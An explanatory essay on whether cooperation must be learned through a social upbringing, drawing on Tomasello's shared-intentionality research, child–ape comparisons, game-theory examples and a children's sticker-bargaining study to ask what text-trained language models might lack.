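# Whether cooperation has to be learned by growing up among others, and what this means for AI

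## The claim and the ideas behind it

Cooperation is action by two or more people toward a result they want together, such as carrying a table upstairs or running a postal service. Other primates live and forage in groups, but people also cooperate with strangers, through money, laws and institutions. Developmental psychologists disagree about how much of this ability is inborn and how much children learn by growing up among others. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have brought the same question into computer science. They learn mostly by predicting text, without parents or playmates, and some researchers infer from this that they can be fluent and still cooperate poorly.

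Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human intelligence owes its special powers to cooperation.
2. People learn cooperative skill in social life, and the skill rests on a developed view of the world: beliefs about what other people are like, which norms hold and what counts as fair.
3. Language alone does not supply that view.
4. So an AI trained on text will lack it.

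The opening premise, about evolution, does not establish the next one, about childhood, because evolution might have built cooperation in and left children little to learn. The psychologists Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello (2007) support the second premise with a thought experiment in *Cooperation and human cognition*. A child who grew up alone on a desert island would have all the biological preparation for cooperating. They argue that she would still fail to develop the human way of seeing things from several perspectives, because she would have had no interactions to internalise. On their account, a person needs both the inborn preparation and a social upbringing, meaning a childhood of responsive interaction with caregivers and peers, with shared activities and norms that others enforce. A language model has had no such upbringing, and a machine that somehow got one might still lack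 the preparation that lets a human child benefit from it.

### Three accounts of how human intelligence evolved

In 1976 the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that social competition drove the evolution of primate intelligence. In his account, animals that could outsmart their group mates did better, and because the group mates were trying to do the same, an arms race followed. Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the competitive side of the idea in a 1988 book, and it is now called the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis. In this view, cooperation is a tactic. If the hypothesis holds for children, a child who knows where the biscuits are when her friend does not should keep quiet, wait until the friend has gone and eat them herself.

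Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, argued that interaction with other people shapes children's mental skills and in some cases creates them. Moll and Tomasello turned this into an evolutionary proposal, the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis. They accept Humphrey's account for primates in general and add that cooperation, communication and teaching produced what is unique to humans. The proposal centres on shared intentionality, the capacity to form goals, attention and commitments that people hold together as "we". Tomasello and Carpenter (2007), in *Shared intentionality*, give joint attention as a basic case, in which two people look at the same thing and know together that they are doing so. Moll and Tomasello show why this matters with an example set in a hardware store. If a stranger points at a bucket, you are puzzled, but if a friend does so while you are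 shopping for one together, you understand the gesture as "here is one". On this view, the child with the biscuits should point them out to her friend, even if that means fewer for her.

*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* disputes the evolutionary story. It argues that monkey and ape societies are themselves cooperative solutions to problems of survival, above all the danger from predators, so Moll and Tomasello are wrong about where humans differ from other primates. It also calls it special pleading to propose a special cause for a single species. The objection weakens the first premise more than the rest of the argument, because even if cooperation is an old primate habit, children might still have to learn the human version from other people.

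According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which many readers know from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, human minds evolved chiefly to learn what others already know. No individual could work out alone how to build a kayak or make a poisonous root safe to eat. People who copied well therefore did better than people who reasoned well by themselves, and knowledge accumulated over generations. The hypothesis predicts that the child in the example will watch whoever knows how to open the biscuit tin and copy that person, including steps whose purpose she cannot see. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) used the hypothesis's name in the subtitle of *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* points out that Tomasello and his colleagues use the name for their own view, in which shared intentionality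 plays a large part. Here it means the narrower idea about learning from others, which does not require the learner to care about the person she copies.

### Understanding people, working with them and wishing them well

A man calls a retired teacher and says he is from her bank's fraud department. He knows that she trusts the number on her screen, expects a bank to be in a hurry and wants to protect her savings. He calls back exactly when he promised. An accomplice plays a police officer on cue, and by evening her savings are gone.

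The man has social understanding, which means he knows what his victim sees, believes, wants and expects. He also has cooperative skill, the ability to reach joint goals with a partner, which includes coordinating, communicating and keeping agreements. He shows this skill with his accomplice. But he lacks cooperative motivation, at least toward the teacher. People with this motivation want the joint goal or the other person's good even when exploiting that person, meaning gaining at their expense, would benefit them more. Someone can also have the motivation before they have the skill, like a four-year-old who is desperate to help with the cake and pours in the salt.

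The psychologists Tomasello and Carpenter write of "skills and motives" for shared intentionality, and they contrast using others as social tools with sharing information and goals with them. *Trust and Cooperation* argues more directly that an agent gains from understanding others well enough to predict their goals and actions, whether they are partners, enemies or prey.

Arguments about AI often ignore this distinction. People who conclude that a text-trained system "will lack it" could mean that the system misunderstands people, that it understands them but is bad at working with them, or that it does both well but doesn't care about anyone's good. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A trickster presumably had parents and playmates too, so a social upbringing doesn't guarantee good will.

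### Two measuring instruments: Maxi's chocolate and the prisoner's dilemma

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to predict their actions from these. The standard way to test it is the false-belief test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 with a story about a boy called Maxi. Maxi puts his chocolate in one cupboard and goes out to play. While he is out, his mother moves it to another cupboard. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for his chocolate when he comes back.

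The right answer is the first cupboard, even though the chocolate is no longer there. The test works only if Maxi's belief is false. If it were true, a child could answer correctly by saying where the chocolate is, without considering what Maxi thinks. Moll and Tomasello argue that children come to understand false belief through several years of conversation, in which misunderstandings and requests for clarification keep showing them that other people know different things. If so, it matters a good deal whether a learner has to take part in such conversations or can learn the same thing by reading millions of them. In either case, the test measures only social understanding, so the trickster, whose trade is creating false beliefs, would also pass it.

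Researchers study motivation using games with payoffs. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, without talking first, whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, the players are Ann and Ben, and the payoffs are in pounds, with Ann's listed first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

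If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays her more either way, and the same is true for Ben, so two players who care only about their own money end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. A social dilemma is any situation like this, where each party gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates.

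Cooperative motivation changes how much each choice is worth. Suppose Ann values each pound Ben gets at a fraction *w* of a pound of her own. If Ben cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates if *w* is above two thirds. If Ben defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so she cooperates if *w* is above one quarter. Ann will therefore cooperate whatever Ben does if she cares more than two thirds as much about his money as about her own.

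Repeating the game makes motive harder to infer. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that Ben cooperates until Ann first defects and then always defects. Ann earns 3/(1 − *p*) on average by always cooperating and 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*) by defecting from the start, so cooperating is at least as good when *p* is at least one half. A wholly selfish Ann will then cooperate just as a friend would, so cooperation in a long game may show only skill and foresight. A single round, or a last round that both players know to be the last, is therefore better evidence of motive. Even there, a player may cooperate to obey a rule rather than out of concern for the partner.

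### What "trained on text" means

Developers build a language model in two stages, pretraining and post-training. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, in pretraining the model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model to make the missing word more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. In post-training, developers use examples and rewards to shape the model's behavior. According to *Interrogating artificial agency*, ChatGPT's post-training combined supervised learning, in which the model imitates sample conversations, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of its answers become the reward.

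Pretraining puts some pressure on a model to track beliefs, since a good predictor of the Maxi story has to favour the first cupboard. It puts no comparable pressure on a model to prefer kindness, because the model improves just as much by predicting the trickster's next line as by predicting his victim's. Cooperative motivation, or behaviour that looks like it, would more plausibly come from post-training. It is debatable whether feedback from paid raters has anything in common with an upbringing. The feedback conveys norms and penalises the model for breaking them, but the model and the rater share no activity or history. The phrase "trained on text" in the argument's conclusion describes only part of how these systems are made.

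### Who holds the full claim

Tomasello's own statement about AI is more modest than the four-line argument. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) proposes that studying biological agents and their evolution could help make AI more human-like. He writes that animals on the line leading to humans had a series of distinct, increasingly complex "agentive architectures", and that humans then formed shared agencies that they coordinate through language. He uses "architecture" to mean roughly how a creature's control system is organised to pursue goals, choose actions and check the results. In *The Evolution of Agency*, he ties four types of agency to groups of ancestors: goal-directed agency to early vertebrates, intentional agency to early mammals, rational agency to early apes, and shared agency to early humans, who were the first to have it.

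This is advice about where engineers might look for ideas. It leans toward the premise that language is not enough, because it treats language as a late development that helps creatures coordinate once they have goals and can act on them. But "could profit" is a much weaker claim than "will lack". Someone could accept the whole proposal and still expect a text-trained model to make a decent colleague, since engineers need not build things in the order evolution did.

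The mathematician David Mumford comes much closer to the full claim. Mumford (2026), in *AIs and Humans with Agency*, compares an employee working with colleagues to children in cooperative play, and stresses that people take about twenty years to become competent at planning and acting with others. He argues that answering questions about society from vast reading "is not the same as learning your place in a society". He says an AI office assistant would have to begin as an apprentice, getting to know its co-workers and remembering its mistakes. Mumford supports this with the slow maturing of the connections between the frontal lobe and the rest of the brain. That is good evidence about how long humans need, but we can infer little from it about a learner built differently. He also suggests that novels are simulations of social life, though he is unsure whether training could make use of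 them. Pretraining data already include a great many novels, so this question bears closely on whether an AI has to learn cooperation by growing up among others.

Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, draws directly on Vygotsky. ZPD stands for "zone of proximal development", the range of things a child can do with an adult's help but not yet alone. In Wallis's example, a small girl wakes and says something like "duck". Her grandfather takes it as a request and walks her to the pond, and she learns that the sound leads to ducks well before she learns that it refers to them. Wallis thinks language models are stuck at the stage of using words for their effects, and that someone would have to teach them to think with symbols, through interaction. Chai and Railton (2026) report in *Agency in Humans and AI* that agents built on language models have made progress in reasoning and planning, which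 makes the part about symbols look doubtful, but Wallis's point about interaction does not depend on that part.

In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, the neuroscientists Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) argue that human models of the world are social from the start, whereas language models acquire language passively, outside the situations in which people produced it. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) likewise argue that infants learn actively, through goal-driven actions adapted to a social world. Yet Pezzulo and colleagues concede that acting for oneself might prove unnecessary if the data were large and varied enough to cover every situation that matters. They also call the models that people form through social engagement "inherently prosocial", which conflates understanding with good will, since people who deceive others also formed their models through social engagement.

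Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the premise about language. In an interview that Wallis quotes, he says that being really good at predicting the next word requires understanding what people are saying, so training for prediction forces a system to understand. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) argue more cautiously in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who dismiss the models as "just next-token predictors" still need to give an argument for doing so. Neither position settles anything about motivation. Even if Hinton's reasoning is sound, it only shows that the system would understand tricksters and teachers equally well.

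*How could we make a social robot?* argues that the problem is instead that language models are not attempting to communicate at all. It describes human communication as getting a message across to someone in a particular situation, using whatever signals are available. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduces. She thinks it is a mistake to see the models as individual agents, and regards them as "cultural technologies", like writing, libraries or internet search, through which people get at what other people have made. If she is right, a language model lacks the will to cooperate only in the sense that a library does. Her view is harder to apply once developers give a model tools, a task and colleagues to deal with, because its choices then affect those colleagues whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

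## Children and apes compared

If human intelligence grew out of cooperation, young children should differ from apes mainly in how they deal with others, and the difference should appear before they have learned much at school. Herrmann and her colleagues tested this in 2007 with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year. The chimpanzees, from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, averaged ten years old, and the orangutans, from a care centre in Indonesia, averaged six. None of them had seen the tests before.

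Each child or ape spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward while someone moved it, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to pull in something out of reach. The other six were about other people. In the social learning task, the child or ape watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then tried it. The three communication tasks were to understand a hint about where a reward was, to point to get one, and to choose a suitable gesture depending on whether the experimenter was looking. The two theory-of-mind tasks, neither of which tested false belief, were to follow someone's gaze and to work out what a person had tried and failed to do.

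| Correct answers (%) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and about twice as well on the social ones. A human brain is roughly three times as large as an ape's. If the extra size simply gave people better memory, faster learning and sounder inference, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task. The results don't rule out the "bigger brain" explanation, because the toddlers matched chimpanzees who were mostly years older, which could be a sign of greater general ability. But anyone who argues this still has to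 explain why the children's lead was so much larger on the social tasks.

Leaving out social learning, a single task with three trials, shrinks the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks from 38 percentage points to 20. When the task was to point to a hidden reward, all three species did about equally well. These two-year-olds differed from the apes mainly in that they copied others. That fits the narrow version of the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which is about learning from others, at least as well as it fits the idea that cooperation made people clever.

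### The missing general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, or *g*. Herrmann, Hernández-Lloreda and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees*, analysed how scores on 15 tasks correlated in 106 chimpanzees and 105 children. Both species had a spatial factor. The chimpanzees had one other factor, and the children had two others, one physical and one social. Tomasello and Moll (2010), in *The Gap is Social*, take the absence of a general factor as further evidence that people are not just apes with "more cerebral horsepower".

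Whether a general factor appears within one species is weak evidence about how that species compares with others. The factor describes how members of the species differ from one another, not how far apart two species are on average. If every child scored ten points higher on every task, the children would be better at everything, but the correlations among their scores would stay the same. To find out whether species differ in general ability, researchers have to compare species. *A Modular Mind?* (Amici, Barney and colleagues, 2012) compared seven kinds of monkey and ape on 17 tasks. Differences between species that held across all kinds of task explained 17% of the variation in performance, and differences tied to a particular kind of task explained another 17%. The study included no humans and no social tasks, but its result suggests that primates differ somewhat in general ability.

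Noisy tests can also hide a general factor. The observed correlation between two tasks is, on average, the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the tasks' reliabilities. A task's reliability is how closely a second testing would reproduce the first. Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman (2019), in *The Structure of Ape (Hominoidea) Intelligence*, examined 86 other chimpanzees who had taken a version of the same battery twice, about two and a half years apart. For the typical task, scores from the two testings correlated at only 0.24. If that were the reliability of each task, two tasks measuring exactly the same ability would also correlate at only 0.24 on average. The real reliability is probably higher, since chimpanzees can change in two years, but noise can still hide a general factor.

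Kaufman and her co-authors did find a general factor in these 86 chimpanzees, alongside several narrower ones. When they tried the same models on Herrmann's 106, most of the calculations failed to reach a solution. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* reports similar trouble with tests of self-control, attention and working memory, where the data were not enough to tell whether one, two or three factors lay behind the scores. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (Bohn, Völter and colleagues, 2026) followed 48 apes for a year and a half. Apes who did well on one non-social task tended to do well on others, but their scores on social tasks did not correlate with each other or with anything else. "Social cognition" may therefore not be a single ability in apes. The uneven averages in the table are still good evidence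 against the simplest "bigger brain" account, but the missing general factor adds little to that evidence.

### From helping to giving reasons

Herrmann's test battery measures social understanding and the ability to learn from others. A child could get every item right without caring whether anyone else got what they wanted, so psychologists have to give children a partner to observe cooperation itself.

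**Helping** starts in the second year. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult run into trouble in front of 24 children aged 18 months. For instance, he dropped a clothes peg and couldn't reach it, or walked into a closed cabinet with his arms full of books. He offered no reward, but 22 of the children helped at least once. Three young chimpanzees who had grown up with humans also helped, but only when the person was reaching for something. The children understood more kinds of trouble, and they wanted to help. The experiment doesn't show how much they wanted to, since fetching a peg takes a toddler almost no effort. In terms of the prisoner's dilemma between Ann and Ben, it shows that the weight *w* a child gives to someone else's good is above zero, but not that it is above two thirds.

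**Joint goals** appear at about the same age. Warneken and his colleagues gave children of 18 and 24 months four activities to do with an adult, two with a practical result and two just for fun. In one game, the child and the adult each lifted a side of a small trampoline to keep a ball bouncing. Partway through, the adult stopped. According to Tomasello and Moll, every child tried at least once to get him to start again, some by pulling him back to the game by the arm. Three human-raised chimpanzees did similar activities. They worked well with the adult to get food out of an apparatus, but they showed no interest in the games and never tried to bring the adult back, even when food was at stake.

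Tomasello and Moll conclude that the children had a shared goal and were reminding their partner of it. In *Collaborative partner or social tool?* (2012), Warneken, Maria Gräfenhain and Tomasello tested whether children of 21 and 27 months instead treat a partner as a tool, tugging at her arm the way they would shake a toy that has stopped working. The children urged their partner on just as often when they could have reached the goal alone as when they needed her. They also did so more when she was unable to continue than when she was unwilling, which would make no sense if they saw her merely as a tool.

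By three, children also share what they have worked for together. *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) describes an apparatus that brings food within reach only if two partners pull at the same time. Chimpanzee pairs often succeeded when the food lay in two piles. When it lay in one, the dominant animal often took everything, and the other soon stopped pulling. Pairs of three-year-olds kept working together either way. In another experiment, three-year-olds divided rewards more equally after working together than after working side by side or not working at all, while chimpanzees showed no such difference. Sharing means giving something up, so it is better evidence of motivation than helping is. A different test, such as a bargaining game played for stickers, is needed to see what children do when they can profit from a partner's weakness.

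Children begin **enforcing norms** at about three. In *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), Hannes Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello showed two- and three-year-olds a made-up game called "daxing", played by pushing a block across a board with a stick. Then a puppet announced that it would dax and did something else. Three-year-olds objected, often in general terms such as "that's not how it goes". Two-year-olds objected less and rarely put it as a rule. The puppet's mistake did the children no harm, so they were defending the game itself. Younger children show hints of this. In one of Warneken's games, toddlers always caught a falling toy in a can, as the adult had shown them, although their hands would have worked just as well. The chimpanzees, when they played at all, used their hands.

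**Giving reasons** to a partner and weighing the partner's reasons develop most clearly around age six or seven. In *Children's meta-talk in their collaborative decision making with peers*, Bahar Köymen and Tomasello (2018) had pairs of five- and seven-year-olds decide what an unfamiliar animal needed. The two children in each pair had heard different things, one from a better source than the other. Pairs of both ages usually settled on the better-supported answer, but the seven-year-olds were more likely to discuss the evidence itself, for example how one of them knew. So five-year-olds can already reason together, and the ability to examine the reasons themselves comes later.

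It is less clear how much of this children learn from others. Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, doubt that a baby kept alone for a year would understand other people's goals on first meeting them. But they also report almost no research linking any particular kind of experience to differences in the early steps. Babies come to understand intentions even in some cultures where adults hardly treat them as having any. By contrast, children come to understand beliefs at somewhat different ages in different cultures, and conversation seems to matter a great deal. The case that children need a social upbringing is therefore stronger for understanding beliefs than for the early wish to join in, which appears in almost any normal human surroundings. Raising babies in isolation would settle the matter, but it is not permitted.

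### Do these tests underrate apes?

In a 2008 letter to *Science*, Frans de Waal, Christophe Boesch and two other primatologists objected that Herrmann's comparison was unfair to the apes. The children had a parent in the room and dealt with a member of their own species, while the apes dealt with a human, sometimes through a mesh panel.

Herrmann and her colleagues had partly anticipated this. They pointed out that earlier studies with the same social tasks had found no significant difference between human and ape partners. They had also measured how readily each participant approached new people and objects, and the children were shyer than the apes. The apes also matched the children on the pointing task, which they probably would not have done if they had been too uneasy to deal with a human. The social learning result is harder to defend. In 2005 Andrew Whiten, Victoria Horner and de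 Waal taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups a different way to get food out of the same device, and most of the other chimpanzees adopted the method taught to their own group's expert. Chimpanzees can evidently learn techniques from each other, so their 10% score in Herrmann's task may be due as much to the demonstrator being human as to their own ability to learn.

An ape's history also matters. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, group, sex, rearing and previous experience with research strongly predicted how Bohn's 48 apes performed. Bohn adds that nobody has yet built tests specifically for great apes. Chimpanzees also can't represent all great apes. In *Differences in the cognitive skills of bonobos and chimpanzees*, Herrmann, Hare and colleagues (2010) found that bonobos did better on theory-of-mind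 tasks and chimpanzees did better on tasks involving tools and physical causes.

Boesch bases his own objection on wild chimpanzees. In a commentary printed with the 2005 article by Tomasello and colleagues, he describes 274 group hunts in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. In 77% of them, the hunters filled four roles. A driver pushes the monkeys in one direction through the trees, blockers keep them from scattering, a chaser runs after them, and an ambusher climbs ahead to cut them off. Individuals can play most of the roles and sometimes switch during a hunt. He thinks the division of the meat shows that the hunters are not acting only for themselves. Drivers make 1% of the captures and receive about a third as much meat as those that make captures, while individuals who follow on the ground make 81% of the captures. A selfish chimpanzee should therefore wait below and let others drive. If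 they all did that, group hunts would be rare, but the Taï chimpanzees hunt about 250 times a year.

Tomasello and Moll reply that each chimpanzee could be taking the best position still open, with no plan or agreed goal. In their 2012 article, Tomasello and colleagues argue that the captor shares meat because he cannot defend a whole carcass, and that those who harass him most get the most. Boesch's figures make it hard to see driving as the best move in any single hunt. But the same animals hunt together hundreds of times, and with that much repetition even a wholly selfish chimpanzee can have reason to take the worse role in one hunt. The hunts are better evidence of cooperative skill than anything from the laboratory, but they are weak evidence of motive. Boesch adds that nobody has yet seen chimpanzees plan a hunt together beforehand.

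The captivity objection applies in a different way to the experiments on helping and joint goals, because each study tested only three young chimpanzees. Later findings have also been more favorable to apes. Tomasello and colleagues acknowledge that chimpanzees will sometimes help another get food, though only if the helper has no chance of getting it herself. That condition bears closely on the definition of cooperative motivation used here, because chimpanzees have not yet been shown to help when acting selfishly would gain them more.

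### Tools and hidden causes

Another objection is that the human advantage isn't purely social even at this age. In the physical half of the battery, the children and chimpanzees had equal scores for causality, but their results differed greatly between tasks. Given a stick and a reward out of reach, 74% of the chimpanzees got the reward, compared with only 23% of the children. But the children were better at all three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting, such as inferring from a noise where the reward was. Without the stick task, which was a single trial, the children average about 80% on causality and the chimpanzees 63%.

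Herrmann and her co-authors concede that what distinguishes people may be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including beliefs and desires. They answer that this grasp could have evolved for understanding people and spread to objects later. But it could as easily have evolved for understanding objects and spread to people. Someone who makes stone tools has to understand what a blow will do inside the stone, and benefits from that understanding even if he works alone. Another sign of a broader difference is that the children were better than the apes at holding back an impulse, and that in all three species, individuals with more self-control did better on the battery's physical tasks but not on its social ones.

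The two explanations may be hard to separate, because people also learn toolmaking by watching others. Tomasello and his colleagues suggested in 2005 that early humans became good at reading intentions partly by copying how others made and used complex tools, which requires seeing what each step is for. On this account, people first came to understand others in order to learn techniques, which they could do even from someone they disliked, and the wish to share goals came later.

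### Babies who need more than a mother

The anthropologists Sarah Hrdy and Kristen Hawkes trace the same traits to childcare. Other ape mothers do almost all of it themselves, but among humans, fathers, grandparents and others provide about half the care after early infancy, a system biologists call cooperative breeding. According to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera, 2017), this help let mothers have babies closer together, so a baby had to compete with siblings for the attention of several adults, some of whom it hardly knew. Babies who could read an adult's mood and make themselves good company got more care. On this account, shared attention began as a way for infants to get care, long before anyone needed it for hunting.

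This explains something that Tomasello's earlier theory could not. He had argued that shared intentionality evolved because adults came to depend on finding food together. But babies smile at people from a distance at about six weeks and point things out just to share them at about a year, more than a decade before they would have to forage. They also use these skills with adults. In a commentary on the 2005 article, Celia Brownell, Sara Nichols and Margarita Svetlova note that one-year-olds who know each other exchange looks or sounds less than once an hour. The three researchers found little sign of cooperation between children of the same age until around the end of the second year or later.

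The childcare account also leaves laws, contracts and grammar unexplained, since a child can win over a distracted grandmother with charm and some insight into her mood. Marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys, are cooperative breeders too. Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik surveyed such species and concluded that shared care makes animals more helpful, yet marmosets have nothing like human culture. Chimpanzees can understand a good deal about each other but help much less readily than marmosets do.

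Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera combine the two accounts. Skills that first helped babies get care also proved useful to older children and adults, and the demands of adult foraging then favoured children who practised them early. They add that children learn to cooperate as equals mainly from other children, since adults have all the power and can impose rules. If they are right, caregivers and playmates teach different things, and a social upbringing needs both. Their account also makes it harder to contrast cooperation with competition, because the skills used in cooperation began as a way for siblings to compete for care.

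### Apes in human homes

These comparisons don't show whether apes fall short because of what they are or because of how they grow up. Several families and laboratories have tried to find out. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son Donald. Gua was quicker to respond to spoken requests at first, but Donald overtook her. She never said a word, though Donald started to imitate her food barks. Another couple, Keith and Catherine Hayes, raised a chimpanzee called Viki from soon after birth and, with years of training, got her to say about four words.

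Upbringing made a real difference to apes' social understanding. Speaking is a poor test of this, since apes have little control over their voices, but they do far better at understanding speech. Kanzi, a bonobo who grew up among people at a research centre in Atlanta, learned to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard. When Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, many of them too odd for him to have heard before, he carried out 72% correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. Kaufman and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Jamie Russell and others in which apes raised in such language projects did better on the social part of Herrmann's battery than apes raised by their mothers or in a nursery. Some of that advantage may come from familiarity with people and their puzzles, which would support de Waal's complaint.

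Growing up with people seems to have done much less for apes' wish to share. Apes who live with humans learn to point, but almost always for things they want. Kanzi, too, used his symbols overwhelmingly to ask for things. The three chimpanzees who never called their partner back had also grown up with people. They took part in another experiment, on swapping roles. A woman held out a plate for the chimpanzee to put a toy figure on, then gave the chimpanzee the plate and held up the figure herself. Two of the three held out the plate or a similar object at some point, but only after prompting, and never with the glance at the woman's face that would have made it an offer. Some children hold out the object and glance at the adult's face without prompting at 12 months.

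Moll and Tomasello imagine a child alone on a desert island, who is born prepared to cooperate but has nobody to learn from. A home-raised ape is in nearly the opposite situation. People feed it, play with it and talk to it, but it learns from them mostly what helps it get things. A social upbringing apparently teaches cooperation only to a learner that already finds shared attention and shared activity rewarding. If the same is true of machines, giving an AI system caregivers and playmates would achieve little unless its designers also gave it a similar disposition.

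The evidence is weak in places because few apes have been raised in homes, Gua's stay was short, and no family has treated an ape exactly as it would a child. But dogs and wolves, which are easier to raise in numbers, show a similar pattern. In 2003 Ádám Miklósi and his colleagues taught dogs and hand-raised wolves to get at a piece of meat, and then made the task impossible. The dogs soon turned to look at the person behind them, while the wolves mostly kept trying on their own. People had raised both, but only the dogs had ancestors bred for thousands of years to live with humans. Later experiments found that some hand-raised wolves follow a pointing finger well, so the contrast isn't absolute.

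## Do children copy others or exploit them?

The toddlers in Herrmann's tests outdid the apes mainly by copying, but those tests gave them no chance to profit at a partner's expense. In *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* (2021), Baimel, Juda, Henrich and colleagues had 280 children in Vancouver, aged three to seven, play a bargaining game for stickers. The researchers wanted to know whether the children would use what they observed about another person to get more stickers, or just copy how they had seen someone else play.

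### The rules and the payoffs

In each round, a proposer divides four stickers between two baskets. A responder picks one basket, and the proposer keeps what is in the other. Each child first watched two adults play three rounds, then took over as proposer for four rounds against the same responder. The children took home the stickers they won.

The best split for the proposer depends on the responder. If the responder always takes the fuller basket, the proposer gets one sticker from a 3–1 split, none from a 4–0 split and two from an even split. If the responder always takes the emptier basket, the proposer gets three, four and two. Suppose the proposer doesn't know the responder and thinks they will take the fuller basket with probability *q*. A 3–1 split then earns the proposer 3 − 2*q* stickers on average and a 4–0 split earns 4 − 4*q*. Both are less than the two from an even split if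 *q* is above one half, so a proposer who thinks a stranger is more likely than not to be greedy should split evenly.

Baimel and colleagues randomly assigned the children to four conditions. If minds evolved to outwit others (the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis), children should watch the responder and adjust. If minds evolved to learn from others (the cultural intelligence hypothesis), children should copy the proposer.

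| Condition | What the child saw | Split if copying | Split if outwitting | Even splits in round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A box hid the baskets | Nothing to copy | No information about the responder | 62% |
| Even | 2–2 split | 2–2 | As in Control | 91% |
| Nice | 3–1 split, responder took one | 3–1 | 3–1 or 4–0 | 28% |
| Selfish | 3–1 split, responder took three | 3–1 | 2–2 | 28% |

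Copying earns the child less than an even split only in the Selfish condition. There, a child who copies the 3–1 split gets four stickers over four rounds, while a child who splits evenly gets eight. In the Nice condition, copying earns more than an even split but one sticker a round less than putting all four in one basket.

### What the children did

Most children copied what they saw. Seeing even splits made them split evenly more often than in the Control condition, and seeing uneven splits made them split evenly much less often. The comparison between the Nice and Selfish conditions is the most informative, because the proposer did the same thing in both and only the responder differed. Children who were paying attention to the responder should have split evenly more often in the Selfish condition, but the two conditions did not differ in the first round.

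Generosity is an unlikely explanation. Suppose a child values each of the responder's stickers at a fraction *w* of one of her own, as Ann did with Ben's pounds. Against a selfish responder, a 3–1 split in the responder's favor is worth 1 + 3*w* to her, and an even split is worth 2 + 2*w*. She would prefer the 3–1 split only if *w* were above one, that is, if she valued an unfamiliar adult's stickers more than her own.

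Baimel and colleagues describe the effect of experience as small and found that the demonstration still mattered more than experience in the last round. But their estimates imply that even splits against the selfish responder rose from just under 30% in the first round to about 45% in the fourth, while even splits against the nice responder fell slightly, to about 25%. These figures are imprecise, but they suggest that the children were beginning to notice whom they were playing against. Children can also be slow to give up a method someone showed them. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* reports that most children who tried a second way of opening a puzzle box later went back to the first, even when the second was more efficient.

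Age mattered mainly in the Control condition, where the odds of an even split roughly doubled with each year of age. The odds hardly changed in the Selfish condition, so older children gave up stickers about as readily as younger ones. An even split is also the fair one, so the trend in the Control condition may reflect a sense of fairness rather than growing shrewdness.

### Copying steps that do nothing

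Before dividing the stickers, the adult proposer always did five things that had no effect on the result: saying there were four stickers, counting them aloud, tapping each one twice, shuffling them and lining them up again. Psychologists call copying such useless steps overimitation. It can be sensible for a learner who can't tell which steps matter.

If people evolved the ability to read minds to learn better, children who are good at it should be better at telling which steps matter and so copy fewer useless ones. If people evolved it to outwit others, these children should win more stickers. The researchers measured theory of mind with a false-belief test, a set of storybooks and a questionnaire for parents. Children who passed the false-belief test copied about a third fewer useless actions than children of similar general ability who failed it. The results from the other two measures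 were in the same direction, though the estimate from the parents' answers was very uncertain. Children with higher general ability copied more useless actions. None of the measures reliably predicted who would choose the split that earned the most stickers.

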